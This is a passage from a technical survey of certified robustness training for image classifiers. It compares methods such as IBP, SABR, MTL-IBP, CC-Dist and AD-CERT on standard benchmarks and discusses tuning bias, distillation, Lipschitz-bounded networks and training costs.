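Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ increased. Certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise first and then fall, as it had with SABR's box size. The best value of $\alpha$ depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to give up and how long the verifier may run.

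De Palma and colleagues found that, for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the most accurate estimates of the worst-case loss did not produce the best networks. Müller and colleagues had assumed that more accurate estimates would do better, as had Mao and colleagues, who introduced TAPS. De Palma and colleagues held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest with five values of $\alpha$ per radius. They then ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin for 100 of the held-back images, and used the resulting loss as a stand-in for the true worst case. The networks with the smallest sum of ordinary loss and branch-and-bound loss had training losses that were too high at 2/255 and too low at 8/255.

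The result at 2/255 is more convincing. The branch-and-bound loss can't be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it is certainly too high. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss might still be close to the true value, since the branch-and-bound loss may be well above that value after 15 seconds. The comparison is also small, with a hundred images and five settings. Still, it undermines the usual explanation of why SABR and TAPS work, because the accuracy of the loss estimate alone doesn't predict which network will be best.

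De Palma and colleagues conclude that the freedom to tune between the two extremes matters more than the particular formula. Their best evidence comes from retuning SABR. Earlier work had reported a certified accuracy of at most 21.36% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. When they tuned it as carefully as their own three losses, it reached 25.85%, within about half a point of all three. Much of the simpler losses' apparent improvement over SABR therefore came from better tuning.

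### Matching a teacher's features

Certified networks trained with expressive losses still have much lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained networks. Two methods from 2026 try to reduce this gap by distilling from a frozen, adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture.

CC-Dist, the method that De Palma used to train the students described earlier, adds a distillation term to CC-IBP. It compares features, meaning the activations that enter the last affine layer. If $h$ gives the student's features and $h^t$ the teacher's, the ideal penalty would be the largest mismatch over the box, $\max_{x'} \|h(x') - h^t(x)\|_2^2$, with the teacher always looking at the unaltered image. Computing it exactly is intractable, but interval bounds on the student's features limit it:

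$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} \|h(x') - h^t(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \max\left\{(\underline{h}_i - h^t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - h^t_i)^2\right\}.$$

This holds because the distance from a fixed number is always largest at one end of an interval. CC-Dist doesn't use the full intervals, however. It shrinks them towards the features at the attack point, with the same $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP:

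$$\underline{h}^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{h}, \qquad \overline{h}^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \alpha\, \overline{h}.$$

With $w$ features, the training loss, apart from the usual regularisation, is

$$L_{\mathrm{CC}} + \frac{5}{w} \sum_i \max\left\{(\underline{h}^\alpha_i - h^t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}^\alpha_i - h^t_i)^2\right\},$$

so the penalty is five times the average mismatch per feature.

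The example network has a single feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$, with value 2 at the attack point and interval $[0, 5]$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the interval shrinks to $[1.8, 2.3]$. The margin is 3 minus the feature, so the upper end gives 0.7, which equals CC-IBP's mixed margin. De Palma proves that this match holds whenever the last layer is affine, which is why both terms share one $\alpha$. If the teacher's feature were 1.5, the mismatch would be $0.8^2 = 0.64$, compared with 0.25 for the attack point alone and 12.25 for the full interval.

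De Palma varied the parts of the method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| No distillation (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 |
| Student's features at the attack point only | 81.74 | 64.22 |
| Student's features on the unaltered image only | 81.52 | 64.50 |
| Full intervals for the student's features | 79.84 | 63.93 |
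| Teacher's features at the attacked input | 81.39 | 64.15 |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84 | 63.11 |
| Logits instead of features | 80.61 | 63.65 |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 81.48 | 62.52 |

These results come from single runs. Over six runs, the full method averaged a certified accuracy of 64.43% (95% confidence interval ±0.24 points), so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The teacher's robustness clearly matters, because an ordinarily trained teacher raised the student's clean accuracy just as much but left its certified accuracy below that of CC-IBP. The interval part of the penalty matters much less, since matching features only on the unaltered image did about as well.

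De Palma also added distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, adapting the penalty to each. At 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points, though the certified gain exceeded the variation between runs only for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP clearly improved. A stronger teacher didn't help on Tiny ImageNet. A residual network with 50.90% clean accuracy produced a student about a point worse in both clean and certified accuracy than the student of the CNN7 teacher, which had 47.18% clean accuracy. But De Palma had trained the residual teacher for only 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100.

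### Matching a teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, takes MTL-IBP and replaces the correct label in the attack term with the teacher's opinion. Let $P_t(x)$ be the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the unaltered image and $P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ those that the student assigns at the attack point. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

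The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Unlike CC-Dist, AD-CERT uses no interval bounds in its distillation term, and the teacher does not affect the interval term.

The change gives the attack term a finite target. The gradient of the KL term with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's. With the correct label as the target, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches its minimum. If the teacher instead gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. In the example network, the attack term would push the margin up from 1 to 1.39 but no further. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The change also means that AD-CERT isn't an expressive loss in the strict sense, because the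 KL term can be lower than the adversarial loss and so doesn't indicate the worst-case loss.

To choose this term, Melis and colleagues first trained students on CIFAR-10 without interval bounds. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 42.48%. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities only on unaltered images reached 0.52%, one that matched them at attacked inputs reached 41.64%, and one that matched the teacher's features at attacked inputs reached 37.49%.

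With the interval term restored, they tested the design at the same radius:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.85 |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 53.31 | 35.37 |
| Teacher at the attacked input | 51.79 | 35.03 |
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 53.80 | 34.80 |

The teacher's robustness accounts for only about half a point here. Even a teacher with standard training, evaluated on the unperturbed image, led to higher certified accuracy than CC-IBP, so some of the benefit may come from softer targets in general. Over three runs, AD-CERT's certified accuracy varied by about 0.15 points, compared with 0.90 for MTL-IBP.

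### Features or probabilities?

Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist. They trained both in the CTBENCH library, with the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier. CC-Dist used the same hyperparameters as AD-CERT, except that on Tiny ImageNet both methods used an earlier, untuned loss weight.

| Benchmark, radius | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
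|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist on all three benchmarks, by up to 5.40 points, but lower clean accuracy. At the two small radii, CC-Dist resists AutoAttack better, so its certified accuracy is lower there mainly because its robustness is harder to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 10% of the images are neither successfully attacked nor certified for CC-Dist, compared with about 3% for AD-CERT. A larger $\alpha$ might have raised CC-Dist's certified accuracy while reducing its advantage in clean accuracy.

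The comparison therefore doesn't show that probabilities are five points better than features. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-Dist reached 64.60% at 2/255. When each method uses its inventors' settings, AD-CERT leads by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on these benchmarks. Melis and colleagues note that the two set-ups use the same $\alpha$ and weight penalty for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and name the teacher as the main remaining difference. They tried four teachers at 8/255, and AD-CERT led by 0.8 to 1.5 points with each. They did not repeat the test at 2/255, where the gap is largest.

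In De Palma's ablation, distilling features even beat distilling logits by almost a point. His logit version applied the KL term to CC-IBP's mixed margins, which brought interval bounds into the distillation, whereas AD-CERT keeps them out. Melis and colleagues suspect that this coupling regularises the student too strongly. But in De Palma's tests, CC-Dist did no better when interval bounds were removed from its penalty, so the coupling probably doesn't explain a gap of five points.

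## Certified accuracy on the standard benchmarks

The table shows recent results on the standard benchmarks. Each cell gives the clean accuracy followed by the certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 | – |
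| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 | – |
| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | – |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 | – |
| CC-IBP | – | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 26.41 / 13.56 |
| CC-Dist | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 28.62 / 14.12 |
| AD-CERT | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | – |
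| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the first four methods automatically. When comparing their results with earlier ones, they list two networks per method and benchmark, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six training runs, and the AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, is the only entry that is not a CNN7 with ReLUs.

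On MNIST, training for certification lowers clean accuracy very little. With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 99.50% of the unaltered images correctly, according to *CTBENCH*, which is less than a point more than with AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reaches 91.27%, and even CC-Dist is about 10 points lower at 2/255 and 36 points lower at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training reaches only 47.96%, and CC-Dist is four points lower.

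Few groups have trained on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels because it takes a lot of computation. Certified accuracy there rose from 6.13% with IBP in 2018 to 8.73% with CROWN-IBP in 2020, 13.30% with Exp-IBP in 2023 and 14.12% with CC-Dist. Clean accuracy rose from 16% to almost 29% over the same period. The verifier can certify only about half of the images that the CC-Dist network classifies correctly.

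### Retuning the older methods

Training and verifying a CNN7 takes so long that most papers compared a new method with scores copied from earlier papers. Those scores came from different training schedules, verifiers and time limits, and researchers had often tuned the older methods poorly. *CTBENCH* therefore retrained six certified training methods in one library, tuned each one, and checked every network with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

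They also found two mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a large batch into parts to save memory and computed the mean and variance separately for each part, which removed the benefit of the larger batch. Others used one set of statistics for the attack and another for the ordinary loss, so the two parts of the training loss were computed on slightly different networks. The new library computes the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout. They also tuned the penalty on large weights, because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

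Kaulen and colleagues later retuned four of the methods with a much broader search. The next table gives the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP, one of the strongest recent methods, minus that of each of the two older methods, in percentage points.

| Benchmark, radius | Lead over IBP: original papers | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues | Lead over CROWN-IBP: original papers | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
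|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 2.06 | 2.82 | 0.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 | 8.16 | 5.59 | 8.47 |

At the two large radii, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP was only about half a point, and it disappears once both methods are well tuned. At the two small radii, the lead remains about eight or nine points after tuning. TAPS's lead over IBP on MNIST at 0.3 also shrinks with tuning. In the original papers, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than TAPS did. After the retuning in *CTBENCH*, it left 2.48% more, a difference of 15 images out of 10,000.

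### Comparing Pareto fronts

Choosing one network to represent each method can be misleading because a network can often gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* has 1.2 points higher certified accuracy than the original MTL-IBP network, but 1.3 points lower clean accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's Pareto front contains each of its networks that no other network from the same method dominates. In the first table, at 2/255, neither SABR (80.15% clean, 64.44% certified) nor MTL-IBP (79.87% and 64.54%) dominates the other, but both dominate the MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* (78.82% and 64.41%).

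Kaulen and colleagues found the fronts by running three searches of 100 trials each for every method and benchmark. Each trial trains one network with a different combination of settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the weights in the loss. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicts both accuracies for untried combinations, and the next trial uses the combination predicted to improve the front most.

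Branch and bound would take too long to run in every trial, so the search estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked only a selection of networks from the resulting front. The estimates usually ranked networks in roughly the same order as the final results, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some good networks.

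The search still found networks that dominate nearly all earlier results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. At 2/255, one SABR network reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, compared with 79.24% and 62.84% in the original paper. To check whether differences in the code explained the gains, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the published settings and got similar scores in most cases. The largest clear discrepancy was for MTL-IBP at 8/255, where certified accuracy measured with quick bounds was 2.3 points lower with their code, so the code does not seem to have given them an advantage.

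IBP also gained 5.4 points in clean accuracy and 1.8 in certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet over its scores in *CTBENCH*. CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 and 3.8 points, respectively, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. An important reason is a larger weight $\kappa$ on the ordinary loss. Recent work had set $\kappa$ to zero, but it was still above one half at the end of training for the best CROWN-IBP network at 2/255.

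Turning off loss fusion probably also accounts for some of CROWN-IBP's improvement on CIFAR-10. *CTBENCH* used loss fusion, but Kaulen and colleagues turned it off on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy barely changed, from 22.14% to 22.20%.

Many of the best settings for the newer methods also differ from those in the original papers. SABR's best networks at 2/255 used a training radius about 1.5 times the test radius, and the training attack covered an even larger region. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, the selected $\alpha$ was 0.001, the smallest value in the search range, so a smaller one might do better.

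### Little progress at large radii

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the combined front includes networks from all four methods. The table shows three networks from each method's own front, again with clean accuracy listed first.

| Method | Highest clean accuracy (%) | Middle of the front (%) | Highest certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
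| SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy, but the older methods are best for users who want a clean accuracy above 60%. CROWN-IBP's network in the first column is even slightly better than SABR's in both clean and certified accuracy.

The design of the search may have helped the older methods. Only IBP and CROWN-IBP could mix in the ordinary loss through $\kappa$, which makes it easy to trade certified accuracy for clean accuracy. The search also limited SABR's small box to half the allowed radius, and SABR's network with the highest certified accuracy used that limit. De Palma uses 0.7 times the allowed radius in this setting.

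Still, progress has been slow. In 2021, Shi and colleagues' IBP network had 48.94% clean and 34.97% certified accuracy. The highest certified accuracy for a ReLU network in the first table is AD-CERT's 35.84%, less than a point higher. Clean accuracy has improved more, rising by six points at about 35% certified accuracy, with CC-Dist averaging 55.18% clean and 35.05% certified. Better tuning of plain IBP accounts for more than half of this gain, as Kaulen and colleagues found an IBP network with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy.

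Interval-based training may be close to its limit on MNIST at 0.3. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the field should take only large improvements on this benchmark seriously. One reason for the limit may be that some images are hard for every current method, perhaps because they are ambiguous or unlike the training images. In *CTBENCH*, the verifier could not certify any of six networks, each trained with a different method, on 452 of the 10,000 test images. Each network fails on about 620 images, so nearly three quarters of its failures are common to all six. If the networks failed independently, there would be practically no images on which all six fail.

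### Tuning on the test set

Most of these scores are too high because researchers chose the training settings using results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments, as did De Palma, to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones.

A test score depends partly on luck, since a network may happen to do better on the 10,000 test images than on new ones. Choosing the configuration with the highest score favours lucky ones. If 100 equally good configurations had scores that varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 1.25 points too high on average. The error is usually smaller in a real search, because most configurations are clearly worse than the best and have little chance of getting the top score.

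To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, tuned all four methods on those images, and then certified the chosen networks on the test set. The front tuned on the test set strictly dominated the one tuned on the held-out images for every method at 2/255, and in almost all cases at 8/255. They plot the differences but give no summary figure, and conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the difference may arise because setting images aside leaves fewer for training.

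Comparisons between methods are less distorted than the scores themselves, provided each method had a similar number of trials, but the methods in the first table did not. Kaulen and colleagues chose from 300 trials, whereas De Palma took CC-Dist's main loss settings on CIFAR-10 from earlier work and mainly varied the teacher. The table therefore probably slightly favours the four automatically tuned methods.

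The random seed adds a similar error. The search trained each configuration only once, so a lucky run could put it on the Pareto front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations with three seeds, some dominated others on average. The largest standard deviation was about half a percentage point, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

### Comparison with adversarial training

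The next table compares certified training with ordinary training and with EDAC, a strong adversarial training method. The figures for ordinary training and EDAC come from *CTBENCH*. The certified networks were trained with AD-CERT on MNIST and with CC-Dist on the other benchmarks. The attack is AutoAttack throughout.

| Benchmark, radius | Ordinary training: clean (%) | EDAC: clean / under attack (%) | Certified training: clean / under attack / certified (%) |
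|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 |

Certified training comes within two points of EDAC's accuracy under attack on every benchmark except at 8/255, where the difference is six points. The gap in clean accuracy is larger, especially at 8/255, where EDAC is almost 24 points ahead. But the verifier certified none of the first ten images on any benchmark for EDAC, as with the adversarially trained teachers described earlier.

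*CTBENCH* also reports that certified training can give higher accuracy under attack than ordinary PGD training at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR reached 36.11% and PGD 35.93%. This result probably reflects a weak PGD baseline, since De Palma's PGD-trained teacher reached 41.62% with the same architecture but a different schedule.

Larger networks considerably widen the gap between empirical and certified accuracy. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives 74% as the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it by training on 300 million generated images with more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. A CNN7 reaches only 42% with EDAC, so most of the gap between the best empirical and certified results comes from network size and the amount of data. Certified training cannot yet use either on the same scale.

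Certified accuracy also does not predict how well a network handles other changes to an image. *CTBENCH* tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as added stripes and changes in brightness. Certified training helped greatly with some corruptions and hurt with others, and methods with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better at handling them.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

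Lipschitz-bounded networks, the main competitor to ReLU networks at 8/255, do not need a separate verifier. If no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$ and the network never enlarges a change, each logit changes by at most $\epsilon$, so the margin between the top logit and any other shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$. Computing the logits is therefore enough to certify any prediction whose margin exceeds $2\epsilon$.

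One such design, the ℓ∞-dist net, replaces the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance between the neuron's input and its weights. This distance cannot change by more than the input does. SortNet generalises this design with neurons that sort their inputs.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, 4.6 points above the best ReLU network in the first table, with about the same clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is also higher than the accuracy under attack of any of the certified ReLU networks, so better verification of those networks could not close the gap. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

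SortNet does much worse at small radii. It is eight points behind AD-CERT at 2/255 and more than 12 points behind MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. It is not the best at every large radius either, since its certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 is about half a point below that of the best ReLU networks.

### Extra generated data

Generated images can improve Lipschitz-bounded networks further. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added up to ten million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated and 30% were real. These are their best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for each kind of network:

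| Network | Real images only (%) | With generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist net | 34.25 | 37.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| SortNet without dropout | 37.44 | 41.78 |

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, helped SortNet when it trained only on real images but not when generated images were added. This suggests that the generated images also work mainly by reducing overfitting. This fits with Altstidl and colleagues' finding that the networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained most. The best result is 1.4 points above SortNet's published score of 40.39%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

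Adding more generated images did not reliably bring further gains. The ℓ∞-dist net did best with one million, and for the other networks the difference between five and ten million was small. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to eight points in other work on Lipschitz-bounded networks, but also cites Prach and Lampert, who found that certified accuracy grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. In *LipNeXt* (2026), making the network larger in experiments with extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Its results are not comparable with the figures here because it limits the Euclidean length of the change to the image.

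Altstidl and colleagues did not test networks trained with interval bounds, so their results do not show whether generated images would help the ReLU networks in the first table. The images might help at small radii, where certified training often overfits. At 8/255, interval bounds regularise training strongly, which probably leaves less overfitting to correct.

### Which rankings hold up

The most reliable result is that SABR and MTL-IBP have higher certified accuracy than plain IBP at 2/255. The original papers, *CTBENCH* (using the verifier MN-BaB) and Kaulen and colleagues (using α,β-CROWN) all report this gap, which is much larger than the variation between training runs. After both rounds of retuning, CROWN-IBP has higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 but lower at 8/255.

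The time limit has little effect on these comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues recovered nearly the same fronts on CIFAR-10 after reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, but needed 250 seconds on Tiny ImageNet. A longer limit raises certified accuracy, but usually by similar amounts for the networks they compared.

Leaving out branch and bound can reverse the order, however. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone:

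| Method | Certified with CROWN (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 57.82 |
| IBP | 53.21 | 57.50 |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09 | 68.76 |
| SABR | 46.29 | 64.06 |

With these quick bounds, the two newer methods rank last, although their networks resist attacks better. Someone who can run only quick verification should therefore not choose a method from the first table without retuning it for these bounds.

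The ranking of SABR and MTL-IBP is much less certain. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP led by 6.8 points in *CTBENCH* but by only 1.8 in the wider search, and in De Palma's experiments the two were nearly equal, at 26.37% for MTL-IBP and 26.46% for SABR. The large gap in *CTBENCH* therefore probably came from poor settings for SABR, even though that benchmark was meant to tune all methods fairly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better for high clean accuracy at small radii and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, but at 2/255 the difference in certified accuracy is only about a tenth of a point.

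The benefit of distillation is also hard to separate from that of tuning. De Palma's comparison, with otherwise similar training, shows that distillation helps at small radii. But at 2/255 a tuned SABR network trained without a teacher reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, about as good as CC-Dist. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues report 28.19% certified accuracy for AD-CERT, the highest among the methods they compare, but they take their MTL-IBP figure of 27.73% from *CTBENCH*. The tuned MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67% with nearly the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy on that benchmark, about four points above MTL-IBP's, but its certified accuracy is three points lower. Kaulen and colleagues did not include either distillation method in their search, so AD-CERT and CC-Dist might improve as much as the older methods did if tuned the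 same way.

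## What training costs

How much extra computation certified training takes depends on the method and the baseline. Training with interval bounds takes roughly twice as much computation per step as ordinary training, and less than adversarial training with a long attack. Computing linear bounds for every layer can take thousands of times as much as ordinary training. The factor of about ten for which certified training is known occurs mostly when a method adds a long attack to the interval bounds, but adversarial training with the same attack then takes almost as much computation.

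### Passes per training step

Each step of ordinary training runs a batch of images forward through the network, then works backward to compute the gradient for the weights. *CTBENCH* uses this forward and backward run as its unit, here called a pass. The table gives the number of passes per step for $K$ classes and an attack of $k$ steps. The entries for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and for full CROWN follow from the estimates in earlier sections.

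| Training method | Passes per step | With 10 classes and a 10-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | $k + 1$ | 11 |
| IBP | 2 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | $K + 1$ | 11 |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | $k + 2$ | 12 |
| AD-CERT, CC-Dist | $k + 2$, plus a forward pass through the teacher | just over 12 |
| Full CROWN or the exact polytope bound | about $Ln$ for $L$ layers of $n$ neurons | about 7,000 for 7 layers of 1,024 |

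In ten-step PGD training, each attack step needs its own forward and backward computation before the program can update the weights, so a step of IBP training takes less than a fifth as many passes. IBP needs a third pass if the training loss also includes the ordinary loss, as it does in many of the best configurations of Kaulen and colleagues.

For methods that combine attacks with interval bounds, the number of attack steps determines how much computation training takes. MTL-IBP takes ten passes with the eight attack steps that De Palma and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and three with the single step they use elsewhere. The statement about an order of magnitude is correct for the eight-step attack if the comparison is with ordinary training, but PGD training with the same attack takes nine passes, so the certified part adds only one.

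TAPS is harder to place because its attacks, one per class, cover only the later layers. If the earlier layers account for a share $t$ of the computation in a pass, a training step takes

$$2t + K(k+1)(1-t)$$

passes. With ten classes and ten attack steps, this is about 3 passes if the attacked layers make up 1% of the computation and 56 if they make up half.

### Measured times on CNN7

*CTBENCH* also reports how long CNN7 took to train with each method. The table converts these times from seconds to hours. The MNIST and 8/255 runs used an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and the others used an L4, so only times within the same column are comparable.

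| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.1 | 7.8 | 18 | 28 |
| EDAC | 6.1 | 36 | 36 | 56 |
| IBP | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 19 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 1.5 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 56 |
| SABR | 2.7 | 6.7 | 11 | 31 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.5 | 10 | 6.1 | 42 |
| TAPS | 2.0 | 31 | 9.2 | 78 |
| STAPS | 3.9 | 13 | 28 | 92 |

IBP was the fastest method on every benchmark. PGD took 1.5 times as long as IBP on Tiny ImageNet, almost 6 times as long on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 7 times as long on MNIST at 0.1 (not in the table). Every certified method took less than four times as long as PGD.

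This comparison favours IBP because the attacks started from three random points per image, which triples the attack steps. Many other groups use one starting point. If we divide the PGD times by three as a rough correction, PGD still takes about twice as long as IBP at 8/255 but is slightly faster at 2/255.

At 8/255, PGD training took 6 times as long as IBP training, although it used about 15 times as many passes. PGD took ten steps from each of three starting points, which makes 31 passes, compared with two for IBP. One reason the time gap is smaller is that an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, so it can skip computing the gradient for the weights. Pass counts are only a rough guide to training time, since SABR needs one more pass than PGD with the same attack, yet took less time in both CIFAR-10 settings.

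TAPS's training time depends mainly on where it splits the network. At 8/255, the attack covered only the last ReLU layer and what follows it, and training took 9 hours. At 2/255, it covered five ReLU layers and training took 31 hours, despite a shorter schedule.

AD-CERT measures more cleanly how much training time a longer attack adds, since Melis and colleagues timed all their runs on the same type of hardware, part of an A100. On MNIST, they trained for 70 epochs at both radii. The run at 0.1 took 3.3 hours with ten attack steps, and the run at 0.3 took 1.1 hours with one. On CIFAR-10, the run at 2/255 took 7.4 hours for 160 epochs with eight attack steps, while the run at 8/255 took only 4.4 hours for 240 epochs with one.

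*CTBENCH* does not report how long ordinary training takes, but IBP can be compared with it through CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. That method took about twice as long as IBP on CIFAR-10 in the table above, and three to five times as long as ordinary training in Xu and colleagues' experiments. These figures suggest that IBP takes roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, which fits the count of two passes.

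### Linear bounds in 2019

The claim of a very large slowdown comes from earlier methods that computed linear bounds for every layer. Zhang and colleagues write that such methods can slow training by a factor of hundreds. They timed IBP, CROWN-IBP and the polytope method of Wong and colleagues on one RTX 2080 Ti. The polytope method already used 50 random vectors instead of exact bounds. These are five of their ten small and medium networks:

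| Network | IBP (seconds) | CROWN-IBP (seconds) | Polytope method (seconds) | Polytope time / IBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutions, 4 and 8 filters | 245 | 371 | 1,708 | 7 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutions, 16 to 32 filters | 364 | 954 | 35,518 | 98 |
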